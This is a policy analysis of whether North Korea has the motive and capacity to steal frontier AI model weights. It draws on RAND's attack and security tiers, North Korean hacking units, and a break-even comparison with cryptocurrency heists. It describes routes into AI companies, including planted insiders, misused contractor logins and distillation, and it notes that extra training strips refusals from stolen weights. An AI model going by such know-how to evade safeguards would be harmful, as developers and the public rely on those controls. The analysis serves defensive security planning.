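# Whether North Korea Has the Motive and Capacity to Steal Frontier AI Model Weights

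## Model weights, attacker tiers and North Korea's hacking units

North Korea runs one of the world's most active state hacking programs. Its operators steal cryptocurrency to help pay for weapons, copy military designs and read foreign officials' email. The servers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the files that contain the most capable AI models. Those files are expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware could run them. Security planners at these companies have to decide how seriously to take North Korea as a possible thief. That depends on whether the regime wants such a model, whether its hackers could copy one from a defended company, whether the country could run it, and whether Russia, China or a criminal buyer would take it. Most of the public evidence concerns money and weapons, so little of it bears directly on these questions.

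### What the file contains and what it takes to use it

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers and a plan for combining them. Training adjusts the numbers on thousands of processors until the model's output is good. The finished numbers are the model weights. RAND, a US policy research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the product of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the training data and the researchers' improvements. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were frontier models at the time, meaning they were among the most capable yet built.

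Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model (inference) cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

Most customers have only hosted access to a model, sending requests to servers run by the developer or a partner and getting answers back without ever holding the weights. The developer can log those requests, screen them for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. It can't apply any of these controls to a stolen copy. Developers train many refusals into the weights, so a stolen model would at first still decline some requests. But the holder can train the copy further, and experiments on models with public weights have shown that a modest amount of extra training removes most refusals. RAND therefore judged that, for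 someone with the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". The developer also can't recall the weights once they are stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The file is useless on its own, though. Its holder also needs enough accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run large models, to keep the whole model in memory. For example, a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which would fill 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text would require more. The holder also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, because it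 is a small amount of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the file.

A thief would also need serving software to load the weights, spread them across the chips and handle requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A thief with a proprietary model might have to adapt one of these programs or steal the company's own code as well. RAND lists only inference computing and the architecture as prerequisites, which seems fair for a well-equipped thief. In its half-cent estimate, RAND assumes that the chips are available, which is a large assumption for a country under heavy sanctions.

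### Weights, hosted access and research know-how

A report that hackers "got into" an AI company, or that a hostile state "has" a model, could mean that they obtained any of three quite different things.

Hosted access is the easiest to get. A false identity, a stolen password or a middleman's account may be enough, and the user needs no accelerators. However, the developer can monitor the service and switch it off. The user can collect the model's output for distillation, which means training another model on that output to copy some of the first model's abilities. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its study covers mimicry of the weights as well as outright theft. A distilled model is still an imitation, and whoever makes it needs hardware to train it.

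The weights give their holder a working model at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the holder can run the model, train it further and draw value from it without investing in research. North Korea can already download open-weight models, so it would gain from a theft only what the stolen model can do that the best free one cannot.

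That 2026 study is about "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. This knowledge is valuable to a country that builds models. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who learned of it before publication would not have obtained a model, but his country could have used the method to improve every language model it later trained.

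That only works for someone with the chips, data and engineers to train models. If North Korea lacks them, a training recipe is of little direct use to it, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an actor in this position could sell the recipe to a better-equipped one.

The two kinds of secret also leak in different ways. A valuable technique may fit into a few sentences, which an employee can give away in conversation. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so a thief has to exfiltrate them, which means copying them out of the company's systems without permission. A company may reasonably guard its weights much more closely than its know-how, so a successful theft of research documents would be weak evidence that the same hackers could have taken the model. The two kinds of secret are not fully separate, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce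 them.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, uses two matched scales to address this. One of them, operational capacity (OC), ranks attacking operations from OC1 to OC5, and each class has a rough ceiling on people, time and money.

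| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, existing access |
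| OC4 | About 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. These budgets understate a state's resources because they exclude the tools and servers it already has. RAND observes that states build such capabilities once and use them many times, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

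These classes rank operations rather than countries. RAND gives each class a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but warns that the titles are only examples and that the definitions override them. A single state will run operations in several classes in the same week. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. A North Korean officer who sends one infected attachment to a thousand strangers is running a low-tier operation, even though he works for a state. It therefore makes little sense to call North Korea "an OC4 country". One can ask instead what class of operation the regime could mount against an AI company and, separately, what class it would think the target worth.

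Insiders are hard to place on RAND's scale. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the employee has far less money and skill and far more access. A worker placed in the company by a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access plus whatever support the service can provide from outside. RAND lists "candidate placement" among its attack vectors, but how capable such an operation is depends on that support. This matters for North Korea, which gets its people hired by foreign companies in large numbers.

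The second scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level describes a system meant to withstand operations of the same number. The levels are cumulative:

- SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and controls on who can open sensitive files.
- SL2 keeps the weights on servers only and logs all sensitive interactions with them. It does not try to stop insiders.
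- SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and adds a program against insider threats.
- SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND is less confident about its higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it faces. The experts also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least reliable for the state operations that matter most here. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once.

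### The North Korean units

South Korean intelligence put the North's cyber force at around 8,400 people in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026). The most capable units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (Collins, 2026) describes the agency as a combined spy service, combat unit and criminal enterprise that reports directly to Kim Jong Un. The regime has since reorganised and renamed it. Daily NK, a news site that relies on unnamed sources inside the country, dates the decision to June 2025. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) gives the new name as the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, but most documents use the older one.

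Three of the bureau's hacking groups are relevant here. According to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the fullest public account of who directs them, TraderTraitor works under the bureau's 110 Research Institute, Kimsuky under its 63 Research Center and Andariel under its Office 970. The report comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, track breaches of UN sanctions. Its attributions are official, but they rest largely on information from the member governments that outsiders cannot check.

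TraderTraitor steals cryptocurrency. Its operators often pose as recruiters and send engineers a job test that contains malicious code. US authorities blame it for the theft of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Kimsuky collects political and military intelligence, mostly by sending tailored emails to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers in South Korea and the United States. Andariel seeks weapons technology. The NSA (2024), the US signals intelligence agency, and the FBI publicly warned that the group mainly targets defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations. Andariel has also attacked US hospitals with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The press often calls all three groups "Lazarus", a label that MSMT considers imprecise and uses sparingly.

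North Korea's IT workers take remote technology jobs under false names and pass their wages to the state. They are part of a scheme rather than a single unit, and MSMT traces them to many government and party bodies, including the defence ministry, the atomic energy ministry, the munitions department and Office 39, which raises money for the leadership. Clifford and colleagues, who work at the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia, estimate that there are thousands of these workers and think they choose employers partly by opportunity. In the cases the researchers observed, the workers searched internal documents at their employers and at client firms where they worked as consultants.

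North Korea's hacking units divide financial theft and espionage only loosely. Clifford and colleagues class TraderTraitor, which they track as Jade Sleet, as purely financial. But they also find that North Korean operators have used access from financially motivated intrusions to collect intelligence, and that spying units also steal to fund themselves.

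## The main views on the threat

Few writers discuss North Korea and model weights together. Writing on who might steal weights is mostly about China, and writing on North Korean hackers is mostly about cryptocurrency, so the main views on the threat come partly from arguments about other subjects. Two of these views have been argued fairly fully in print. One is that weights are worth too little to a state like North Korea, and the other is that people underrate North Korea because they are watching China. Hardly anyone openly argues that North Korea would steal a model for a richer state. RAND's work also implies that a company should plan for attackers of a certain capability, whatever country they come from.

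### Why weights might not be worth stealing

The best short case for treating North Korea as a minor threat is Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which was online by November 2025 and doesn't mention North Korea. Banerjee goes through the reasons an attacker might have for stealing weights and judges how good each one is. He says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, but it covers most of what a thief could hope to gain.

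Banerjee thinks the obvious way to make money from a stolen model, putting it online and charging for access, would fail because a state such as Russia lacks OpenAI's GPUs and economies of scale and so couldn't match its prices. A thief might do better with a model the developer had not yet released, if it offered more for the money than anything on sale. But Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model and undercut the thief, unless corporate bureaucracy slowed it down.

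A thief might also hope to learn from the weights how to build such models. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture. He allows that a thief could get the developer's secrets by asking the model if it had learned them, for instance from training on internal documents. One reader objected that current models don't seem to contain information about how their developers trained them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

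Banerjee suggests that another state might pay North Korea $100 million or more for the weights, but he doubts they are worth much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He thinks the points above also apply to a buyer, which couldn't expect to profit from selling access and would learn little about building models. He also assumes that the only buyers would be countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) puts the lead of closed models at about six months and finds that it has held steady for several years. That is longer than Banerjee's figure, but still a short lead for $100 million.

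Banerjee also argues that a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model because it would face diplomatic consequences for robbing an American company. The developer could prove the theft by, for example, training the model to react to a secret passphrase and then trying the passphrase on the suspect copy. This diplomatic argument seems to be the part of his case that applies least to North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions and already blamed for stealing billions of dollars.

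Banerjee still finds two of the listed motives plausible. The first is misuse. A thief could train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The second is early access to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a future "GPT-8" that OpenAI uses only internally and makes its researchers five times as productive. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leaders. He thinks a model that doesn't help with AI research may not be worth stealing early, especially because developers would tighten security after the first theft.

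North Korea looks badly placed to benefit from that exception, since it has no known frontier research program to speed up. It can also get much of what it might want for free. NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China’s DeepSeek AI model* (2025) argued that R1, a Chinese open-weight model, gave Pyongyang a way to build its own model for military use and hacking. In August 2026, The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* reported that Kimsuky was using open models to avoid the guardrails on commercial services. On this view, the regime would take a risk to steal a few months' advantage that it is poorly equipped to exploit.

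All of this is an inference from Banerjee's list. He writes about states in general and might not accept the conclusion. In a footnote, he considers whether AI could make hacking so easy that weak groups could steal from the leading developers. He isn't worried about these groups because states, which include North Korea, would be "worse and scarier".

### Why North Korea might be underrated

Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* (April 2026) makes the opposite case. It appeared a week after reports that outsiders had used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model on restricted release. The suspects were hobbyists, but the essay is about who will be next and what they would gain.

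The essay starts from how the regime earns its money. Theft is clearly a large business for the state, though Recorded Future goes too far in describing cyber theft as North Korea's entire source of foreign currency. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* (2026) reports that the weapons program also depends on profits taken from North Koreans working abroad. People do most of the work of stealing. Before a heist, operators have to research the target, build fake developer profiles and send tailored messages to individual engineers. Once inside, they have to move through the network to the keys that control the funds, and then launder the money. The essay's example is the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after the thieves had spent months working on one administrator at a company that supplied its wallet software.

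AI agents could do part of each step, which would let the same staff attempt more intrusions and let a junior operator do a senior one's job. Most AI policy debate, with its arguments over chips, energy and export rules, is about whether the United States or China will win a race. Recorded Future argues that North Korea needs only "a 20-30% productivity gain in existing operations", which a model far short of AGI could supply. The essay doesn't explain where the 20 to 30 percent comes from, so the figure is best read as an illustration of how small a gain would matter.

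The essay describes three ways into a restricted model. A contractor's employee can misuse a genuine login, an impostor can get hired (as in North Korea's IT worker scheme), or hackers can break into a supplier and reach the target through its software. Recorded Future considers North Korea the most motivated actor across all three, because the regime can measure its return in stolen money. It wants governments to treat access to AI capability as a sanctions matter, just as export controls already cover missile and semiconductor technology. It also advises cryptocurrency exchanges to prepare for what North Korean hackers will be able to do in three to six months, because their last attacks are a poor guide.

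This argument is about access to models, which stealing the weights would provide but which doesn't require them. The people who got into Mythos didn't need a copy of its weights. Recorded Future also concedes that the model needn't be Mythos, because any comparable capability would do. A reader could accept all of this and still think that North Korea will buy or steal accounts and leave the weights alone. A case about weights would also have to argue that developers can watch and close accounts, and that hackers would go to great lengths for a copy nobody can switch off, but Recorded Future doesn't argue this. The company also sells threat intelligence, so it benefits when readers decide that they have overlooked a threat.

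Others with nothing similar to sell have made parts of the same case. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues in *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) that AI-assisted job fraud serves the regime's strategic aims as well as its need for cash. It describes one worker who cultivated a recruiter in Florida and got an interview with an AI-focused organisation. During the interview he copied the subtitles into a language model and read out its answers to the technical questions. The case shows that a North Korean applicant can get as far as an interview in the AI industry, but he may not have been sent there for the technology, since these workers apply to a great many companies. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* reports a South Korean institute's warning that AI computing could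 multiply the number of thefts each operator attempts.

The clearest statement that North Korea might steal the weights themselves comes from *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay is mainly about China, but it warns that, with security as it then was, American companies were building AGI for the Chinese Communist Party and "even North Korea". Aschenbrenner agreed that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for it would not help China much. He feared that a future model could invent new weapons of mass destruction, which would then spread to dozens of rogue states.

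Aschenbrenner compares AI with nuclear weapons to argue that countries other than the leading AI powers matter. The United States tries hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states even though it would remain far ahead of any small arsenal. Similarly, a stolen model could make North Korea more dangerous without bringing it closer to the frontier of AI research. Banerjee's case is weakest here, because Banerjee has no reply to the possibility that North Korea would steal a model to misuse it. But Aschenbrenner offers no evidence that North Korea wants such a model, and he mostly uses the country as a benchmark for how good security has to be.

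### Stealing for a richer state

Even if North Korea can't make much use of a frontier model, it might pass one to a country that can. The value of the theft would then depend on the recipient, and North Korea's own shortage of chips would no longer matter. It is hard to find a named analyst who argues this outright about North Korea and model weights. The closest is the remark by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about reselling a stolen training recipe, which isn't about weights and doesn't name a country.

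The strongest version of the case has to be pieced together from several sources, none of which makes it. In Aschenbrenner's worst scenario, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models begin to improve very quickly, and the American lead disappears. A government that believed this would pay a great deal for that model's weights at that moment. Banerjee's $100 million would look cheap, and his exception for unreleased research models would apply to the buyer even though it hardly applies to North Korea.

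North Korea also has foreign connections that could help it trade a stolen model. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service notes that it has supplied Russia with weapons, ammunition and soldiers. *Hidden Enablers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how North Korean hackers use China, Russia and Southeast Asian countries for their operations. The regime could trade a stolen model for something it wants, such as military technology, and a buyer might like to have someone else take the blame for the theft. However, neither source describes any trade in AI models. The Estonian service also says North Korean diplomats have begun actively gathering intelligence inside Russia and China too, so these partnerships may be less close than they seem.

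North Korea could steal model weights to order or on speculation. In a theft to order, a foreign government would ask for a particular model and might help with money or access, so the attack could be more capable than any North Korea would mount alone. In a theft on speculation, North Korean hackers would come across weights during another intrusion and look for a buyer afterwards. The regime could do this without any interest in AI if it was in the habit of selling what it can.

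### Defending against a tier of capability

A security team could decline to choose between these views, because its defences have to stop capable attackers of any nationality. A similar position follows from RAND's two studies, although neither explicitly recommends that companies stop ranking countries. RAND's 2024 scales rank operations rather than countries, and the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has the same structure. It describes what a company would need to protect a given secret from an adversary of a given capability, and explicitly leaves judgements about specific adversaries to others.

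Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 work, explained the reasoning behind it in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). He said that because nothing is perfectly secure, it is more useful to ask what it takes to stop attackers with a certain level of resources than to ask whether a system is secure. He also described security as roughly a weakest-link game. A company that defends well against remote hackers but poorly against bribed employees will lose its weights through an employee.

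Many defences also work against very different kinds of attackers. Nevo gave this as one reason RAND puts criminal syndicates and insiders in the same class. A syndicate may have zero-days, software flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about, so it can get past the first line of defence much as an employee can. The company needs further layers against both. Those layers would presumably also hinder a North Korean hired under a false name and an engineer recruited by Chinese intelligence.

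The defences a company needs depend on the attacker's tier. RAND found that eight of its 38 attack vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 operations but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that wants to stop those eight has to buy protections it could otherwise do without, and which state might attack matters little to that decision.

RAND's interviews also support this approach. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A ranking of countries based on known incidents would therefore give too much weight to attacks that victims notice. An exchange knows within hours that its money has gone, while a company may never learn that someone copied a file. This difference alone could make North Korea look more active than quieter states, or make its spying look minor beside its thefts of money.

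Developers already use security tiers to some extent. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for the weights of Claude Opus 4 that were meant to stop non-state attackers. The underlying standard also covers state-backed hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically, so it may or may not cover North Korean operations. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy refers to RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers.

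Choosing a tier still requires a judgment about which countries would attack. SL4 and SL5 cost far more than SL3 and slow down researchers, so whether they are worth it depends on who would spend millions of dollars on an attack. RAND's feasibility scores estimate how likely each method is to help an operation that is already trying to steal model weights, but they don't give the probability that Pyongyang would order one. Aschenbrenner in effect matched tiers to countries in his 2024 reading of Google DeepMind's security levels. He read level 3 as what a company needed against "the North Koreas of the world" and level 4 as the minimum for a chance against top-priority efforts by the most capable states. He noted that DeepMind put itself at level 0.

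### Where the views part

**Relative payoff.** A North Korean team that spends a year targeting an AI company gives up a year of stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges. Banerjee compares stolen weights with free models, and Recorded Future compares hackers who have good AI tools with hackers who don't. Neither considers whether stealing a model would be worth more than another cryptocurrency theft. The answer also depends on how quickly a stolen model loses its value. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo accepted that newer models make old weights less valuable for economic competition, though he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He argued that for someone who wants to do serious harm, a model that was dangerous when stolen stays dangerous after its developer has released newer ones.

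**Interest in technology.** The regime might want a model even if it never made money from it. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service finds that Pyongyang seeks any information that could advance its defence industry, manufacturing and technology. Taken literally, that would put AI companies among its targets, but missile parts may take priority, judging by where its spies have put the most effort.

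**Ability to steal.** The first view could be right even if North Korea has excellent hackers, but the others are right only if it has a real chance against a well-defended company. Public data on its resources is poor. RAND repeats an allegation from a 2015 BBC report on a defector, which put the country's spending on cyber operations at $400 million to $800 million, or 10 to 20 percent of its military budget. If that is an annual sum, it would pay for 40 to 80 operations a year at $10 million each, RAND's ceiling for OC4, but not for one at $1 billion, its ceiling for OC5.

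Banerjee's point about prices applies to a public service with paying customers. A government that wanted the model only for its own hackers would need far fewer chips and wouldn't care whether OpenAI was cheaper. So the first view needs a separate argument that North Korea couldn't run a frontier model even on a small scale, or that it would gain little over a free model if it did.

The transfer view depends entirely on North Korea being able to sell stolen weights, while the other views treat a sale as a possible bonus. If Banerjee is right that only countries in the AGI race would buy, there are very few potential customers. China is the most obvious one, but it has skilled hackers of its own and develops the best open-weight models.

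## Cryptocurrency theft and what a stolen model would have to earn

North Korea's hackers already make large profits by stealing cryptocurrency, and this work occupies the kind of people a model theft would need. They stole at least $2.8 billion of it between January 2024 and September 2025, according to MSMT's October 2025 report. Recorded Future says that the report covers more than 40 heists, and that the US State Department later reported another $400 million stolen in the three months after publication, which took the total for 2025 above $2 billion.

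### What the thefts bring in

The thefts vary widely in size. The Bybit theft of February 2025 brought in about $1.5 billion, more than half of MSMT's total for the whole period. Excluding it lowers the average theft from about $70 million to about $33 million. The Record reported that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 47 North Korean thefts in 2024 worth $1.34 billion, or about $28.5 million each. Chainalysis seems to include many small thefts that MSMT leaves out, so the average depends a good deal on which count is used.

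The thefts have grown since then. In April 2026 the hackers took nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, a theft the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor. In October the exchange Bitget said that North Koreans had stolen more than $387 million from it, though this attribution is Bitget's own. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) covers both cases. Thefts from smaller victims also add up. *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes a scheme called FaceStealer, which used fake video calls to infect the computers of people who hold cryptocurrency or work in the industry, and brought in more than $400 million in 18 months.

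On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor within days. The hackers apparently got in partly through an engineer's laptop and reached the systems that approve withdrawals. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* gives a timeline from TRM Labs, another tracing company. The thieves tested their code on a small scale and started the main theft four hours later. In four minutes, they took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five of Binance's hot wallets, which an exchange keeps online to pay customers quickly. Within another eleven minutes they had reached a bitcoin wallet, from which they took 18,270 coins.

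TRM Labs estimates that the preparation took about 36 hours, but that seems to cover only what the thieves did on public blockchains. Getting into the company probably took much longer, as it did at Bybit. Even so, the theft brought in a great deal for the effort. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs estimated that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

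Chainalysis now puts North Korea's thefts since 2021 at more than $13 billion and calculates that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The $13 billion total is too large to exclude the Binance theft, so the 2026 average presumably includes it too.

The IT workers' wages are additional to the proceeds of these thefts, but the scheme brings in more than wages. Fortune (2025) reported that North Koreans employed at cryptocurrency companies had gained access to privileged information and caused large breaches. The heist figures therefore already include some of these workers' value to the regime.

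### How much of the Binance money is left

Theft figures give the value of the coins when they were stolen. The regime ends up with less, and in the case of Binance possibly much less.

Companies and investigators began freezing the coins within minutes. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by 12 November several platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, and courts had authorised the government to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. On 23 November, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion and announced a court action to forfeit $1.1 billion.

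Binance itself has recovered very little. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reported the first return on 2 December, about $28 million, less than half a percent of the loss. The money was in a stablecoin, a token that a company issues and ties to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The issuer can freeze these tokens and move them without the holder's consent. Bitcoin has no issuer, so investigators have to wait until the thieves pass stolen bitcoins through a company that will cooperate. North Korea earns nothing from the frozen coins as long as they stay frozen, even if Binance never gets them back.

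That leaves about $3.4 billion that nobody has stopped. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. By then, the tracing company Elliptic had followed 2,310 bitcoins, worth $149 million, into coinjoins, transactions that pool many people's coins to hide where each person's went. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) adds that the launderers had moved out 488,000 ether, then worth around $800 million. So perhaps $1 billion was well into the laundering process less than four weeks after the theft. These figures are rough, and prices were falling. CoinLab's figures imply a price of about $64,500 per bitcoin, but its site later listed bitcoin at $58,410.

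When coins are frozen, the loss falls on whoever owns them by then. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then carry the risk. If that happened here, North Korea may already have its money for some of the coins that investigators are still chasing. The Justice Department, however, described TraderTraitor as still laundering the assets itself two weeks after the theft. In either case, the coins frozen in the first few minutes were probably a loss to North Korea, since it hardly had time to sell them.

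*North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, found that outside parties sometimes buy the stolen coins at a discount, but it doesn't give a rate. It also cites MSMT's finding that the Bybit thieves had converted their entire haul into ordinary currency by September 2025, so freezing was evidently much less effective in that case. North Korea might keep from around half of a heist like Binance to most of one like Bybit.

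### What officials think the money buys

M. Scott Proctor, a senior national security official at the Justice Department, said that North Korea "bankrolls its rogue regime and illicit weapons program through cryptocurrency theft". The FBI's Brett Leatherman also said that the regime relies on the thefts to fund its weapons. Owen and També write more cautiously that the funds "are assumed to directly support" the program for weapons of mass destruction. None of them breaks down the spending. Stolen money can also free up other money, so it may not be possible to tell which funds paid for weapons.

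North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are large enough to matter to a government this poor. Recorded Future (2023) estimated that the $1.7 billion North Korea stole in 2022 equalled about 5 percent of its economy or 45 percent of its military budget. That was also almost ten times the value of its recorded exports in 2021. The government would presumably find it hard to interrupt a program that brings in so much of its income to experiment with stealing model weights.

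### The price that would match another heist

The main cost of sending skilled hackers after model weights is the cryptocurrency they would have stolen in the same time, which can be roughly estimated. RAND's $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation is only a seventh of the average theft in MSMT's figures.

MSMT's $2.8 billion over 40 heists is $70 million per successful heist. Suppose that stealing a model takes the same effort as robbing an exchange but succeeds one-fifth as often. For every model they stole, the hackers would then give up five successful heists, so the weights would have to be worth 5 × $70 million, or $350 million, for the regime to come out even. More generally:

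break-even price = takings per heist × share kept after freezes and laundering × effort of a model theft relative to a heist × number of times likelier a heist is to succeed

The $350 million is calculated as if the thieves keep everything they steal. Each row below the starting case changes only one of its assumptions.

| Assumption | Kept per successful heist | Break-even price for the weights |
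|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $70 million | $350 million |
| Average heist in 2024, by Chainalysis's count | $28.5 million | $143 million |
| MSMT's total without Bybit | $33 million | $167 million |
| Freezes and discounts take half of every haul | $35 million | $175 million |
| A model theft succeeds half as often as a heist | $70 million | $140 million |
| A model theft succeeds one-twentieth as often | $70 million | $1.4 billion |
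| A model theft takes twice the effort | $70 million | $700 million |
| Average heist in 2026, by Chainalysis's count | $185 million | $925 million |
| Binance added to MSMT's total, less the $2.9 billion frozen or recovered | $151 million | $756 million |
| Binance added in full | $222 million | $1.1 billion |

The two rows that add Binance count it as a forty-first heist and omit the smaller thefts between September 2025 and October 2026, so their averages are probably too high. Chainalysis's 2026 figure doesn't have that problem and falls between them.

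Every price in the table is above the $100 million that Banerjee suggested a state might pay. Combining favourable assumptions lowers the break-even price to $28.5 million, using Chainalysis's 2024 average, with half of each haul lost and a model theft succeeding half as often as a heist. But this assumes that a leading AI company is only twice as hard to rob as an ordinary cryptocurrency business, and the hackers have since far exceeded their 2024 average.

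The relative chance of success affects the price more than anything else in the table, and it has the least evidence behind it. Lowering it from one-half to one-twentieth multiplies the price by ten, while the disputed share that launderers keep might change the price by a factor of two.

### What the calculation leaves out

Public counts include only successful heists, and nobody outside North Korea knows how many attempts failed. If an attempt on a model is one-fifth as likely to succeed as an attempt on an exchange, the failure rate doesn't change what a stolen model would have to earn. If every exchange heist succeeds, an attempt on an exchange is worth $70 million and an attempt on a model works one time in five, so the model would have to earn $350 million. If only half succeed, the figures are $35 million and one time in ten, which again gives $350 million. But nobody can work out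 that one-fifth ratio without knowing how many attempts failed.

North Korean hackers work in separate groups, but the calculation treats them as one pool of labour. Barnhart told Greig that the regime split its most successful bank-robbing group, APT38, into several arms, including TraderTraitor. Investigators told Owen and També that North Korean groups "won't go too far from what they know works". They were talking about laundering, but the groups are probably no more adventurous in choosing targets.

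The amount a stolen model would have to earn therefore varies widely between units. Since February 2025 the FBI has blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance thefts, which total about $8.1 billion, an average of $2.7 billion each. If the group's attempts to steal models succeeded one-fifth as often, a model would have to be worth $13.5 billion to justify taking the team off cryptocurrency theft. That figure is based on the group's greatest successes and is surely too high as a forecast, but no sensible correction would bring it down to a price anyone has suggested for weights. A Kimsuky officer who spends the year reading diplomats' email would give up almost no cryptocurrency by switching to an AI company as a target, but the regime would lose the email, which the calculation cannot value.

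A commander who moves one team away from exchanges loses whatever that team would have stolen next. If there are more hackers than good targets, that could be much less than the $70 million average, because the remaining teams would still rob the most promising exchanges. The number of large exchanges is limited, and those that survive a theft presumably improve their defences.

North Korea could profit from the weights without selling them. If a stolen model made its hackers 20 to 30 percent more productive, as Recorded Future imagines, and the amount they stole rose by the same proportion, they would take an extra $400 million to $600 million a year, based on 2025's total of about $2 billion. That would exceed the starting case within a year. However, the productivity gain over free models could be close to zero.

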